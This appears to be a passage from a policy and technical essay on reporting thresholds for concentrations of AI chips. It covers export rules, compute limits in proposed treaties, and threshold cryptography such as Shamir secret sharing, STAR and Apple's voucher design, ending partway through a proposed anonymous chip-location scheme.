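To catch every diverted chip, the verifier would have to set the threshold at one, which would leave nobody's location private. US export law is already close to a threshold of one in the countries where diversion is most likely. The rule that set the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries also abolished an exception for small orders, though the requirement exempts recipients with an American parent company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

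A verifier looking for undeclared data centres could set the threshold at several hundred or a few thousand chips. A site of that size needs an industrial power supply and cooling, and must have cost its owner tens of millions of dollars. A verifier trying to detect the training of a large model would instead calculate the threshold.

### From chips to training runs

Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

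C = N·R·u·t

Here N is the number of chips, R the number of operations each can do per second, u the fraction of that peak they achieve and t the running time in seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data and for each other, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for u. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so 1,000 H100s perform

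1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

To reach 10²⁶ operations in the same time takes about 32,000 H100s.

Several laws and proposals use totals of this kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and puts extra duties on its developer (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates training totals of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

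| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| Revoked US reporting line | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Largest runs of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |

The number of chips needed for a training run depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. Eight thousand H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in a year, while 1,000 would take eight years, by which time the model would be long out of date. A secret government project might well accept a year, so a verifier trying to detect a run of that size would have to set the threshold at no more than 8,000 H100s, and lower still if the developer might divide the chips between sites.

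### Size limits in the export rules

Export rules count chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports to most of the world. Countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo each got an allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. A separate exception let any one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The reasoning was that small amounts of computing power do not pose a significant national security risk.

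The Diffusion Rule's exception allowed each company 1,700 chips a year but set no limit for a country as a whole. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, expected the exception to become the weakest part of the rules, because a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Nineteen such companies could together have imported 32,000 H100s in a year, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, without any of them exceeding its allowance. Burga proposed cutting the allowance to 200 in countries where diversion was likely, so that importing the same number would take 160 companies. The allowance would have stayed at 1,700 for chips with approved security features, such as a way to verify their location. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and rescinded it in November 2026.

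The Commerce Department drafted a replacement in early 2026 that came closer to regulating chips by concentration. According to a document that Reuters saw, reported in The Indian Express' reprint *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence, though it could have been exempt if the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient agreed to run software that stopped them from joining a cluster. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits by US officials.

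Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the bottom tier differently, as faster approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The type of chip matters because a thousand GB300s have the computing power of about 3,400 H100s, enough to pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in 90 days. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, as CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reports, and a US official said it had never been more than a draft.

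The rule now in force sets a limit on renting, which BIS (2026) presented as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the controls on shipping chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Russia or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into 758 H100s (95 servers) or 223 of the newer B300s. Running for 90 days, 758 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, somewhat more than half of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists the threshold among the issues companies should consider commenting on.

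### A limit of sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement for this purpose. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

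The agreement would also limit training runs. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and the coalition would ban runs above 10²⁴. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training, in which developers refine a model they have already trained. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²², about six months to reach 10²³, and five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on chips would therefore be the main safeguard against the largest runs, but someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could break the two lower limits without more chips. The draft relies on other measures for those cases, including restrictions on research, whistleblowers and inspections.

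MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the limits are meant to exclude most household and personal use. An H100 has three to ten times the computing power of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them match 48 to 160 home computers. Many universities and small companies would still be over the limit. One objection is that the limit is far too strict, since 16 H100s would need about 2,500 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. But raising it to 64 would cut the time to reach 10²⁴ operations, which the draft treats as the point where danger may begin, from five years to fifteen months. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and say they chose low numbers for that reason. Someone who thinks 10²⁶ operations is safe has no reason to accept a limit of 16.

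| Limit | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, per cluster | 16 | 5 × 10²² | Proposed |
| Burga, per buyer per year | 200 | 6 × 10²³ | Proposed |
| BIS rule on renting, per data centre or linked group | 758 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Rescinded |
| Draft US rule, per installation | 3,400, if GB300s | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Withdrawn |
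| AI Diffusion Rule, per country | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Rescinded |

The largest of these limits is more than 3,000 times the smallest, partly because some limits cover a whole country and others a single cluster, but mostly because people disagree about which danger matters.

### Why a fixed number ages

As chips get faster, it takes fewer of them to reach a threshold set in H100-equivalents. A university that replaced 300 H100s with 300 B300s would go from 300 to about 1,000 H100-equivalents, and a threshold of 1,000 would then expose its location. Counting in H100-equivalents at least makes this increase in computing power visible, whereas a limit of 1,000 chips allows more computing power with each new generation.

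Better algorithms and data also quickly increase what a developer can achieve with the same number of operations, as Scher and colleagues point out. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, 1,000 H100s could train a model in 2029 that would have taken 8,000 in 2026. A government trying to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to keep lowering the threshold, and small holders would lose their privacy as it fell.

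Ansari reports that the computing power used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The EU's threshold singles out the most advanced models for extra duties, so it should rise as those models use more computing power, whereas a threshold meant to prevent a particular kind of harm should fall as causing that harm takes less. Anyone designing a reporting system for chips would have to choose between these two purposes at the start, because the argument for each new threshold would depend on that choice.

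### Splitting the work between sites

Developers normally put the chips for a training run in one place, but techniques for training over slower connections are improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could do a large run together. Seven such sites would be enough for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, if the slower connections didn't reduce their performance. Partly for this reason, the paper recommends tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres, and suggests that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

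The MIRI draft already treated chips networked to work together as one cluster, but that rule is hard to enforce if each site is small enough to escape registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind of split training. The simulation led MIRI to add a second limit, on memory, so that a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 GB in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many sites. The project would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would report it. The estimate extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has attempted, so the factor of five is uncertain.

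A threshold is useful even if it cannot stop a cheater from splitting chips among smaller sites, because it determines how many sites the cheater has to keep secret. Ignoring losses from slow connections, 32,000 H100s fit into 33 sites of just under 1,000 chips each, or 2,000 sites of 16. A government could plausibly hide 33 ordinary-looking buildings. Hiding 2,000 would be much harder, but a threshold of 16 protects the privacy of almost nobody except individuals and the smallest laboratories.

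### Counting by place, by owner or by connection

A threshold also needs a rule about which chips to count together. The easiest rule is to count the chips in one place, but the result depends on how large a "place" is. Singapore is only about 50 km across, so a system that relied on pings would probably treat the whole country as a single concentration, and the threshold wouldn't keep even the smallest owners there from being reported.

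Knowing exactly where chips are doesn't show how many any one company controls. Many data centres rent space to dozens of companies, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips and use them. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, the system would report a building where fifty customers each keep 20 chips, but would miss a company with 900 chips in each of ten buildings.

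Counting by owner solves that problem but creates others. The Diffusion Rule's small-order exception counted by buyer, which made shell companies useful for staying under the limit. The new rule on renting depends instead on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Chip sellers must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, and if the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. None of this information comes from the chip, so a verifier could get it only by linking each chip's device key to a register of owners and keeping that register accurate through every resale.

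Hoefer's objection that a chip's location does not show whom it serves applies to rented chips. Before the new rule, according to National Law Review, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent them in neighbouring countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now applies two tests to such arrangements. The first is the limit of 12 million TPP. The second, which BIS traces to an older rule, is whether a company from one of the listed countries uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A data centre in Johor with 20,000 H100s that rents 800 to a Chinese company would exceed the first limit, though the customer uses only 4 per cent of the site. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to the same company would stay under the first limit but fail the second test.

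A customer can also spread its work over several cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning as the total approaches a limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. Counting chip-hours catches a customer who uses few chips for a long time, whom a limit on cluster size would miss. But each company sees only the hours used on its own cloud, so somebody would have to combine the companies' records.

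Counting chips by how they are connected comes closest to measuring what makes a group dangerous, since chips can train a large model together only if they can exchange data fast enough. The 2023 executive order covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. The MIRI draft uses a threshold of 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet line to a home or ordinary office. The draft US rule would have controlled the connection directly, through its software meant to prevent clustering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes something similar in hardware. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to the outside. Users could still send questions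 to a model and receive text, which takes little capacity, but the chips could not usefully join a larger training run.

This approach is weak because outsiders cannot see cables. The verifier would have to rely on inspectors, physical limits built into the equipment, or the chips' own reports about their neighbours. A fast connection is also easy to add after an inspection, and the software in the draft rule would have run on machines the holder controls. The new rule on renting avoids the technical question by counting "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if they are linked only digitally. That definition would cover split sites, but an official can apply it only after learning how the sites work together.

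### Are small holdings harmless?

Sixteen H100s are mostly too few to matter for training, since they would need about 20 years to perform the operations that went into DeepSeek-R1. They could run the finished model, though, because its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) take up about 670 GB at one byte each, and the chips have 1,280 GB of memory. Someone who wanted to use a capable model for hacking, for example, would need only a couple of servers and somebody else's model, and a reporting threshold above 16 chips would not reveal those servers.

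Smuggling is a harder case because one operation can supply many small holdings. The largest shipments Erich Grunewald described to Transformer, of 10,000 chips, go straight into a data centre, where any threshold up to that size would reveal them if all the chips responded to checks. At eight chips each, the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would contain 592 chips, so a threshold of 1,000 would have missed them even if a single buyer had installed them all in one room.

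A smuggler could also bring 10,000 chips into China as 1,250 separate servers. A system that tracked where the chips ended up would report nothing during the journey, then report them once they were together. The best argument for a threshold is therefore that the size of each parcel doesn't matter, but this fails if the buyers keep the chips apart or take them offline before gathering them. The main estimates of diversion are totals for the whole country and don't show how many of the chips ended up in large clusters. If most did, a threshold of 1,000 would miss little that matters for training, but it would miss nearly all the diverted chips if black-market vendors sold most of them to small companies a server or two at a time.

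Even a harmless parcel of chips can help an investigator, because its serial numbers lead back to a reseller that may have handled thousands more. A system with a threshold of 1,000 chips would miss that lead, but it would protect the privacy of every honest holder with fewer.

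## How can data stay hidden until a threshold is reached?

The simplest way to build threshold reporting is to have everyone send their data to one trusted party, which counts it and publishes only the large counts. Google Maps shows how busy a business is in this way. According to Google, the figures come from people who have turned on Google Timeline, a record of the places they visit, and a business's popular times appear only if enough of them go there. If a verifier received every chip's location in the same way, small holders would have to rely on its promise to look only at large groups.

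A trusted party is cheap to run, counts exactly and can investigate data that look wrong. But people have to trust that its staff won't look up individual records, that nobody will steal the database, that no government will demand a copy, and that the threshold won't change. Google's threshold limits only what Google publishes, and Google still collects the data it needs to count. The same would be true of a size filter in Fleet Intelligence.

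Cryptography can remove part of this need for trust, by making reports unreadable until enough of them match.

### Splitting a secret into shares

The basic method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a secret into pieces, called shares, so that a set number of them can recover it but any smaller number reveal nothing. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

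Suppose the secret is 5 and the threshold is three shares. A dealer, who splits the secret, picks two more numbers at random, here 2 and 3, and writes

f(x) = 5 + 2x + 3x² (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so 21 becomes 4. The secret is the value of the curve at x = 0. The dealer gives each person the value at some other x:

- f(1) = 5 + 2 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 5 + 4 + 12 = 21, which becomes 4
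- f(3) = 5 + 6 + 27 = 38, which becomes 4

The three shares are therefore (1, 10), (2, 4) and (3, 4). To recover the secret, their holders multiply the three values by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results. These multipliers make the x and x² terms cancel, which leaves the secret:

f(0) = 3 × 10 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 22, which becomes 5

Now suppose that only the first two people cooperate. They can work out that the secret is 30 − 12 plus the missing share, or the missing share plus 1, modulo 17. But the missing share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. If it is 4, the secret is 5. If it is 8, the secret is 9, and the curve is 9 + 13x + 5x², which also passes through both of their points. Because the dealer chose the other two numbers at random, all 17 secrets are equally likely, so the pair learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they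 have.

Taking remainders is essential to keeping the secret hidden. With ordinary whole numbers, the first two shares would be 10 and 21. Twice the first share minus the second always equals the secret minus twice the last coefficient. Here the result is −1, so the two holders would know that the secret is odd.

Real systems use much larger numbers, since anyone could guess a secret between 0 and 16. The secret is usually an encryption key, which can protect any amount of data. A higher threshold needs a curve with more terms. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares, where any ten shares recover the secret and any nine reveal nothing about it.

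### Matching shares without a dealer

Shamir's dealer knows the secret, so the devices have to trust him. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes a practical system that needs no dealer. Each device computes the curve from the value it wants to report, so devices with the same value get the same curve without communicating with each other.

Suppose a browser maker wants to know which web pages crash its browser, but should see a page's address only if at least 100 browsers have crashed on it. The numbers for the curve could come from a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random. Browsers that crashed on the same page would hash the same address and get the same numbers. This is enough to protect values that are hard to guess. But if browsers were reporting their users' countries, the browser maker could hash the names of all 200 or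 so countries and see which ones matched.

STAR therefore adds a randomness server, which another organisation should run. The server mixes a secret key into every hash without seeing what the browser is hashing. In the simplest version, the browser turns the address into a point H on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a random number r and sends r·H. The server multiplies this by its secret key k and returns k·r·H. The browser then divides by r to get k·H. The server sees only a random-looking point. Every browser that reports the same address gets the same k·H, and nobody can compute it without the server's help.

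The rest of the process has five steps.

1. The browser hashes k·H into three numbers, a key seed, a curve seed and a tag.
2. It makes an encryption key from the key seed and encrypts the page's address, along with any extra data, such as the browser's version.
3. It builds a curve with the key seed as the hidden value f(0), takes the other coefficients from the curve seed, picks a random x and computes the share (x, f(x)).
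4. It sends the encrypted message, the share and the tag to the browser maker's aggregation server.
5. The aggregation server groups the reports by tag. Once a group has 100 reports, the server uses their shares to compute the key seed, makes the key and decrypts the whole group.

If two browsers happened to pick the same x, they would produce the same share, and the duplicate wouldn't help to recover the secret. With arithmetic modulo 17, this would happen in a group of three browsers about 18 per cent of the time. STAR uses numbers at least 129 bits long, so such duplicates practically never occur.

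The method is cheap to run. With a million reports and a threshold of 1,000, the aggregation server took 20 seconds on a rented machine. Each device did less than a millisecond of computation and exchanged about 1.1 kilobytes of data, and the whole run cost $0.47 at 2022 prices. IETF's *STAR* (2022), a draft internet standard, describes the system as already in use in the Brave browser.

### What STAR still leaks

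The randomness server makes it harder for the aggregation server to guess a reported value from a short list, but doesn't prevent it. The aggregation server can pose as a browser and ask the randomness server about every value on the list. STAR limits this by having devices get their numbers in one period and send their reports in the next, after the randomness server has changed its key. An attacker therefore has to ask about every value before seeing the reports and cannot pick a target afterward.

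If the list of possible values is short, someone could easily query the randomness server for all of them in advance. Davidson and colleagues state that STAR cannot protect values from a small set. Locations are such a set, since a grid of squares 100 km across covers the Earth with about 51,000 of them. At 0.83 milliseconds per request, a single processor core at the randomness server could answer for every square in 42 seconds. The server's operator would have to check that requests came from real devices and limit how many each device could make.

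STAR also reveals the size of every group, including those below the threshold. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, people report their country of birth and the threshold is four. Five people report the United States, four the United Kingdom and three the United Arab Emirates. The aggregation server should learn only the first two answers, but the tags also show that three people share another answer, which the server might be able to guess from outside knowledge.

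The operator of the aggregation server can also send false reports. If the threshold is 100, it can submit 99 reports of a page it chose in advance, so that a single real report unlocks the group. This is a Sybil attack, and every threshold system is vulnerable to it unless something else, such as attestation, shows that each report comes from a separate genuine device. An outsider's device can also prevent the key from being recovered for everyone in its group by sending a wrong share under the right tag.

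Finally, an internet address shows who sent each report, unless the reports go through a proxy that removes it. The randomness server can act as this proxy because the reports are encrypted. Privacy then depends more on the server's operator not working with the browser maker. If the two shared the secret key, they could test guesses for as long as they liked.

Later designs fix some of these problems. *POPSTAR*, by Li, Navot and Tessaro, hides most of the group sizes. Its randomness server helps give each value a random string of bits, and the device wraps its report in one layer of encryption per bit. The aggregation server can open the first layer only when enough reports have strings that start with the same bit, the second when enough share the first two bits, and so on. With a million reports spread evenly over many values and a threshold of 1,000, it would have to stop after about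 ten bits, leaving each rare value mixed with nearly a thousand other reports. Aggregating a million reports took 136 seconds, about seven times as long as in STAR, and the randomness server does much more work. A more robust version also discards false shares.

Shamsabadi, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Nebula*, needed no trusted third party at all. Their system adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what others see. If D and D′ are two sets of data that differ by one person, then for any set S of possible results

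P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

With ε = 1, one person's presence can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Each device takes part independently at random, so the counts are estimates. If each device took part with a probability of one half, a value held by 1,000 devices would usually be counted between 470 and 530 times. That variation hardly matters for statistics about browsers, but it would make it unclear whether a count near a legal limit had crossed it.

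### Apple's threshold of 30 photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan, which it later withdrew, to detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The system would have used secret sharing to count the matching photos in each account.

For each photo it uploaded, the phone would have computed a NeuralHash, a number that stays the same if someone crops or resizes the picture. It would then have compared this number with an encrypted list of numbers for known images, using a technique that hid the result from the phone. The phone would have sent the result to Apple in a "safety voucher" with two layers of encryption, and Apple's servers could have opened the outer layer only if the photo matched. Pinkas explains in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection* that the outer layer held one share of a key to the inner layers of all the account's vouchers.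 Each match would therefore have given Apple one more share, and with enough shares it could have seen low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Employees would have checked these copies before reporting anyone.

Apple (2021) chose a threshold of 30 to avoid accusing innocent people. In its tests, three of 100 million ordinary photos matched by mistake, but it assumed a more cautious error rate of one in a million. At that rate, an account with a million photos would have one false match on average, and a threshold of one would wrongly flag about 63 per cent of such accounts. If errors are independent, a threshold of 30 keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an account below Apple's target of one in a trillion, even for an account with five million photos.

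Apple also wanted to hide how many matches an account had if it was below the threshold, whereas STAR reveals the size of groups below its threshold. The phone would have replaced some real vouchers with synthetic ones that contained only noise but looked like matches. A server that counted 20 apparent matches could not have told how many were real. Once the real matches passed the threshold, the server could have separated them from the noise.

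### Google's rule of several phones

Google's network for finding lost items also waits for several reports before showing a tag's location, but it doesn't use secret sharing to enforce this rule. Google's *How we built the new Find Hub network* (2024) explains that the rule is meant to make it harder to track someone to a private place. A tag hidden in a person's bag will be near many phones at an airport, but may be near only one or two at their home.

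Böttger and colleagues found that Google's server releases nothing about a tag until at least two different phones have reported it, and that the app on the owner's phone then waits for at least four locations, recorded within an hour of one another and within a few hundred metres. The app shows the owner only the average location and rounds the time to ten minutes. Four reports in an hour will normally come from four phones, because Google limits how often one phone can report the same tag. A phone also ignores other people's tags within 100 metres of its owner's saved home address.

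The app's threshold of four phones is easy to avoid. Böttger and colleagues wrote their own program to fetch the reports, and it showed each location as soon as two phones had reported. A stalker with similar software could do the same. The server's threshold of two is harder to get around, but the tag's owner already has the key to each report and could read a single one if Google released it. Google could therefore drop this threshold by changing its server, without altering any tag or phone.

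The rule also makes the network less useful. heise online's *Google "Find Hub"* notes that phones find lost items in remote areas late or not at all. Google's *How Find Hub protects your data* describes a setting that makes a single phone's report enough, if both the tag's owner and the phone's owner choose it. Google's rule counts the phones that detect a tag, so one tag in a busy café would be reported while a thousand tags in an empty warehouse would stay hidden. A rule for concentrations of AI chips would have to count the tags in one place instead.

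### A tag that reveals itself over an hour

A lost AirTag keeps the same Bluetooth address for a day, which helps stalking victims but also lets strangers follow honest owners. Eldridge, Beck and colleagues (2024) point out in *Abuse-Resistant Location Tracking* that a victim's phone picks up nearly everything a hidden tag broadcasts, whereas a stranger's receivers pick up only what a tag broadcasts as its owner passes by. Their design reveals a tag's identity only if the tag stays with someone long enough.

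Each day the tag creates a new secret identity and a curve that hides it. Every four seconds it broadcasts a new public key, as in existing finding networks, together with one share of the identity. Passing phones report the tag's location as usual but do not pass on the shares. The tag sends 900 shares an hour. Someone who collects 591 or fewer, about 39 minutes' worth, cannot recover the identity or even tell that any two shares came from the same tag. A phone that collects 825 can recover the identity and use it to contact the tag and find it. A phone can therefore miss up to 75 broadcasts and still detect the tag within the hour.

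The gap between 591 and 825 exists because the shares, unlike those in STAR, carry no tag to group them by. A phone in a crowd collects shares from many trackers and has to work out which shares lie on the same curve. In the example modulo 17, any three shares with different x values fit some curve, so a fit isn't evidence that they belong together. If a fourth share, such as (4, 10), lies on the same curve, that is good evidence that they do, because a random share would lie on it only one time in 17.

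To make the search easier, Eldridge and colleagues use ten curves at once. Each share consists of one x and ten values, and takes up 242 bits, just within the 248 that they found room for in a current Bluetooth broadcast. With c curves, a privacy limit of t shares and n shares in all, their search can cope if the fraction that comes from other tags is at most

c/(c + 1) × (1 − t/n)

They set n at 3,150, which allows for three tags that stay with the victim for the whole hour, plus other tags that together send half as many shares as one of those three. With c = 10 and t = 591, the fraction is 0.739, so about 2,326 of the shares can come from other tags. At least 824 must come from the tag being identified, hence the threshold of 825. With a single curve and the standard search method, the phone would need more than √(3,150 × 591), about 1,364 shares, which is more than a tag sends in an hour.

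They also tested a version in which the tag changes its share once a minute and repeats it until the next change.

| | New share every 4 seconds | New share every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Different shares sent in an hour | 900 | 60 |
| Most shares that reveal nothing | 591 (39 minutes) | 41 (41 minutes) |
| Shares needed to identify the tag | 825 | 59 |
| Search on a laptop, one stalking tag | 1.3 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
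| Search on a laptop, three stalking tags | 25 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Search on a Raspberry Pi 3, three stalking tags | 6 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| Tag's work for each share | 0.26 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

The Raspberry Pi is a small, cheap computer that stands in for a slow phone. The times for the tag come from a board with the same main chip as an AirTag. For the faster version, that board also needed 12 seconds a day to create the curves. Eldridge and colleagues ran the searches on simulated broadcasts, so they have not shown how the design performs in a real crowd. They also have no proof that the search always succeeds, and rely on tests in which it nearly always did. The tag's address changes every four seconds or every minute, but the Bluetooth specification recommends waiting at least 15 minutes between changes.

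The designers have to choose in advance the maximum number of stalking tags the system can handle, which here is three. If a stalker uses more, the victim's phone may detect none of them, and a pack of four AirTags cost $99. Raising the limit to four would cut the private period to 33 minutes, and raising it to six would cut it to 22. The design also fails to protect a person from tracking by anyone with enough receivers to pick up their tag's broadcasts all the time, because that listener receives as much data as a stalking victim's phone does. IETF's *Finding Tracking Tags* (2025), a draft on the design of finding networks, lists this form of secret sharing as a protocol to consider.

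### Secure aggregation

Sometimes the verifier needs only a total. Secure aggregation lets servers add up numbers from many people without having access to any of the individual numbers. Suppose three sites hold 3, 0 and 8 devices. Each site splits its number at random into two parts that add up to it modulo 17, and sends one part to each of two servers.

| Site | Number | Part for server A | Part for server B |
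|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Third | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| Total, modulo 17 | 11 | 16 | 12 |

Each server adds up its parts and publishes the result. The two results, 16 and 12, add up to 28, which reduces to the correct total, 11, modulo 17. Neither server learns any site's number, because each part alone is random. A real system uses a much larger modulus so that the true total always stays below it.

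The two servers must not share their data, so different organisations have to run them. Li and colleagues say that finding an independent organisation to store the data and take part in every calculation can be difficult and expensive. They cite Prio as evidence, a system that computes sums with two servers and that Google and Apple used in their exposure notifications for Covid-19. In STAR, the two servers don't have to communicate.

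Secure aggregation has no built-in threshold, so it reveals small totals as well as large ones. Anyone who sees the total rise from 11 to 19 when a new site joins knows that the new site has eight devices. To hide small totals, the servers would need to do a further joint calculation that compares the total with the threshold. A related system, Poplar, lets two servers find only the values that many people report, without a separate counter for every possible value. In the comparison by Davidson and colleagues, Poplar took 828 seconds to process 100,000 reports, while STAR took less than half a second.

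### Hardware that does the counting

Another option is to do the counting inside an enclave, a part of a processor that the rest of the computer, and in principle its owner, cannot look into. Devices encrypt their reports with a key that only the enclave holds. A program inside decrypts and counts them, and outputs only the groups that reach the threshold. Attestation lets the devices check in advance that the enclave is running only that program.

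An enclave can apply any rule that a programmer can write, using exact counts and without revealing group sizes. For instance, it could add up the computing power of different chip models, whereas secret sharing only counts shares. An enclave also works when there are few possible values, because outsiders never see anything they could test their guesses against.

But people then have to trust the enclave's maker and its defences against whoever owns the machine. Davidson and colleagues avoided enclaves because they considered them usually too expensive and potentially open to attack. Brave's *STAR Randomness Server* can run in an enclave on Amazon's cloud computers, which protects the secret key and attests which program is using it, while secret sharing still does the counting. An attacker who broke into an enclave that did the counting could read every report. With Brave's enclave, the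 attacker could use the key to test guesses against the reports, but could not read a hard-to-guess value below the threshold.

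## Could AI chips report only when many are gathered together?

Attestation, landmark servers and secret sharing could supply most of the parts for such a system, but nobody appears to have published a way to combine them for AI chips. The two designs described here are therefore illustrations, detailed enough to test against a dishonest holder. Both use an example threshold of 1,000 chips. In the first, each chip sends an anonymous report every day, and the verifier can read the reports only if at least 1,000 of them come from the same area. In the second, the chips on one network count each other and report only if there are more than 1,000.

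### One anonymous report a day

The first design involves three organisations that must not pool their data: the chip's maker, the operator of a randomness server like the one in STAR, and the verifier. Each chip goes through four steps a day.

1. The chip attests to its maker and receives two single-use tokens. The maker signs the tokens without seeing their serial numbers, much as someone could sign a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A token therefore proves that a genuine chip collected it, but not which chip.
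2. The chip sends a random number to the landmark servers in its region, and each server signs the number and returns it. The chip times the replies. Its cell is the area around the server that replied fastest, provided the reply took no more than 1 millisecond, which puts the chip within 100 km.
3. The chip hands one token to the randomness server and gets the secret number for its cell. From this it computes a key, a tag and one share of the key, and it encrypts the name of the cell.
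4. The chip sends the encrypted name, the share and the tag to the verifier with its second token. The verifier groups the reports by tag. With 1,000 shares in a group, it can compute the key and read the cell.

Anonymous proof would be a new feature for AI chips. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, the certificate behind each attestation uniquely identifies the chip. Under this proposal, only the chip's maker would see that certificate.

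In the second step, the chip times the server, whereas usually the server times the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* so that a chip can work out its own position without identifying itself to the server. The servers have to sign their replies. Otherwise, as Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering, the owner of a private data centre could imitate them and make a chip seem 5 milliseconds from a server it has never contacted. The chip also needs a clock that its holder cannot slow down, since a clock running at half speed would halve every measured distance. IAPS warns that precise timekeeping on the chip brings security problems and suggests relying on the server's clock instead, but the server would then learn roughly how far away an unnamed chip is.

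The tokens also stop the verifier from using the randomness server to guess cells, which would otherwise be easy because there are only a few hundred to try. Each query uses up a token, and each chip gets one such token a day, so the verifier would need a maker willing to hand out extra ones.

### Three buildings

Suppose first that a building holds 600 chips and its cell contains no others. Their 600 shares are too few to produce the key, so the verifier cannot read the cell. The verifier would still know that some cell holds 600 chips, because STAR reveals the size of every group.

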